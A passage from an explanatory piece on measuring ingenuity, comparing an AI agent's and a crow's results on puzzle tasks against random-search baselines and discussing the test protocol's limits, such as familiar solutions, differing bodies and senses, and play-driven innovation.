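| Chance that one random attempt works | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Budget of attempts per problem | 11 | 22 | 223 |
| Problems solved | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Problems with a familiar solution (all solved) | 4 | 1 | 9 |
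| Other problems solved | 7 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 11 |
| Pass mark for the other problems | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Transfer problems solved (pass mark 5) | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pass mark is the lowest score that random search would reach less than 5% of the time. All three subjects pass on the problems that were new to them, so each has shown some ingenuity. The agent's 17 out of 20 looked much better than the crow's 11, but more than half of the agent's successes were on problems with familiar solutions.

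The crow falls short on transfer, but with only ten problems, this is weak evidence that it merely learned separate tricks. The researchers should give it more transfer problems before deciding whether it did.

We also can't conclude that the agent is more ingenious than the crow. The agent solved 73% of its new problems and the crow 44%, but the problems were different, and beating random search may be easier on one set than on the other. Children can help here, because they can use a real box or play the agent's simulation on a screen. If a child and the agent work in the same simulation with the same controls, we can compare their scores directly. Another child and the crow could try the same box, as long as both could physically carry out the solutions.

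The budgets give the agent and the crow the same chance of succeeding by luck, but the agent can learn from more than 200 failed attempts and the crow from only ten. So researchers should also report how many problems each subject had solved after each attempt. Random search would solve only about 1% of the agent's problems in ten attempts, so solving half of them that quickly would be impressive.

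To learn about AI agents or crows in general, researchers also need to test several models or several birds, not just repeat the test on one.

### What the protocol leaves out

The protocol can't test art, because a painter may have no goal that an observer could check. Researchers could ask for a picture that meets a list of requirements, as Riedl does, but a picture can meet them all and still be dull. Deciding whether it is good would take human judges like Amabile's.

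The test also sets every subject a problem, but animals can innovate when they don't need anything. For this reason, Ramsey and Meneganzin prefer to speak of opportunities for innovation rather than problems, and they mention Japanese macaques that roll snowballs to play with. Malia once leapt out of her tank, slid across six feet of wet pavement and tapped a trainer on the ankle with her snout, though nobody had asked her to. To study this kind of innovation, researchers could leave a subject alone with some objects and record anything new it does. That is harder with an AI agent, which usually does nothing until someone gives it an instruction, even one as open as "do whatever you like".

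Differences between bodies also matter more than the budgets can correct for. Apes can raise a floating peanut by spitting water into a tube, while crows raise a floating worm by dropping stones into one. Both methods raise the water level, but one may be easier to think of than the other. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports that a preference for certain objects influences crows' choices in these tasks but not children's. A crow may therefore choose the right or wrong object because it likes that object.

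Differences in the senses are at least as big a problem. An AI agent that reads that a room contains a tube of water, a floating worm and some stones doesn't have to pick out the objects that matter, while a crow has to notice the stones among the twigs and leaves. Giving the agent camera images instead would remove that hint, but then it might fail only because it didn't recognise a stone.
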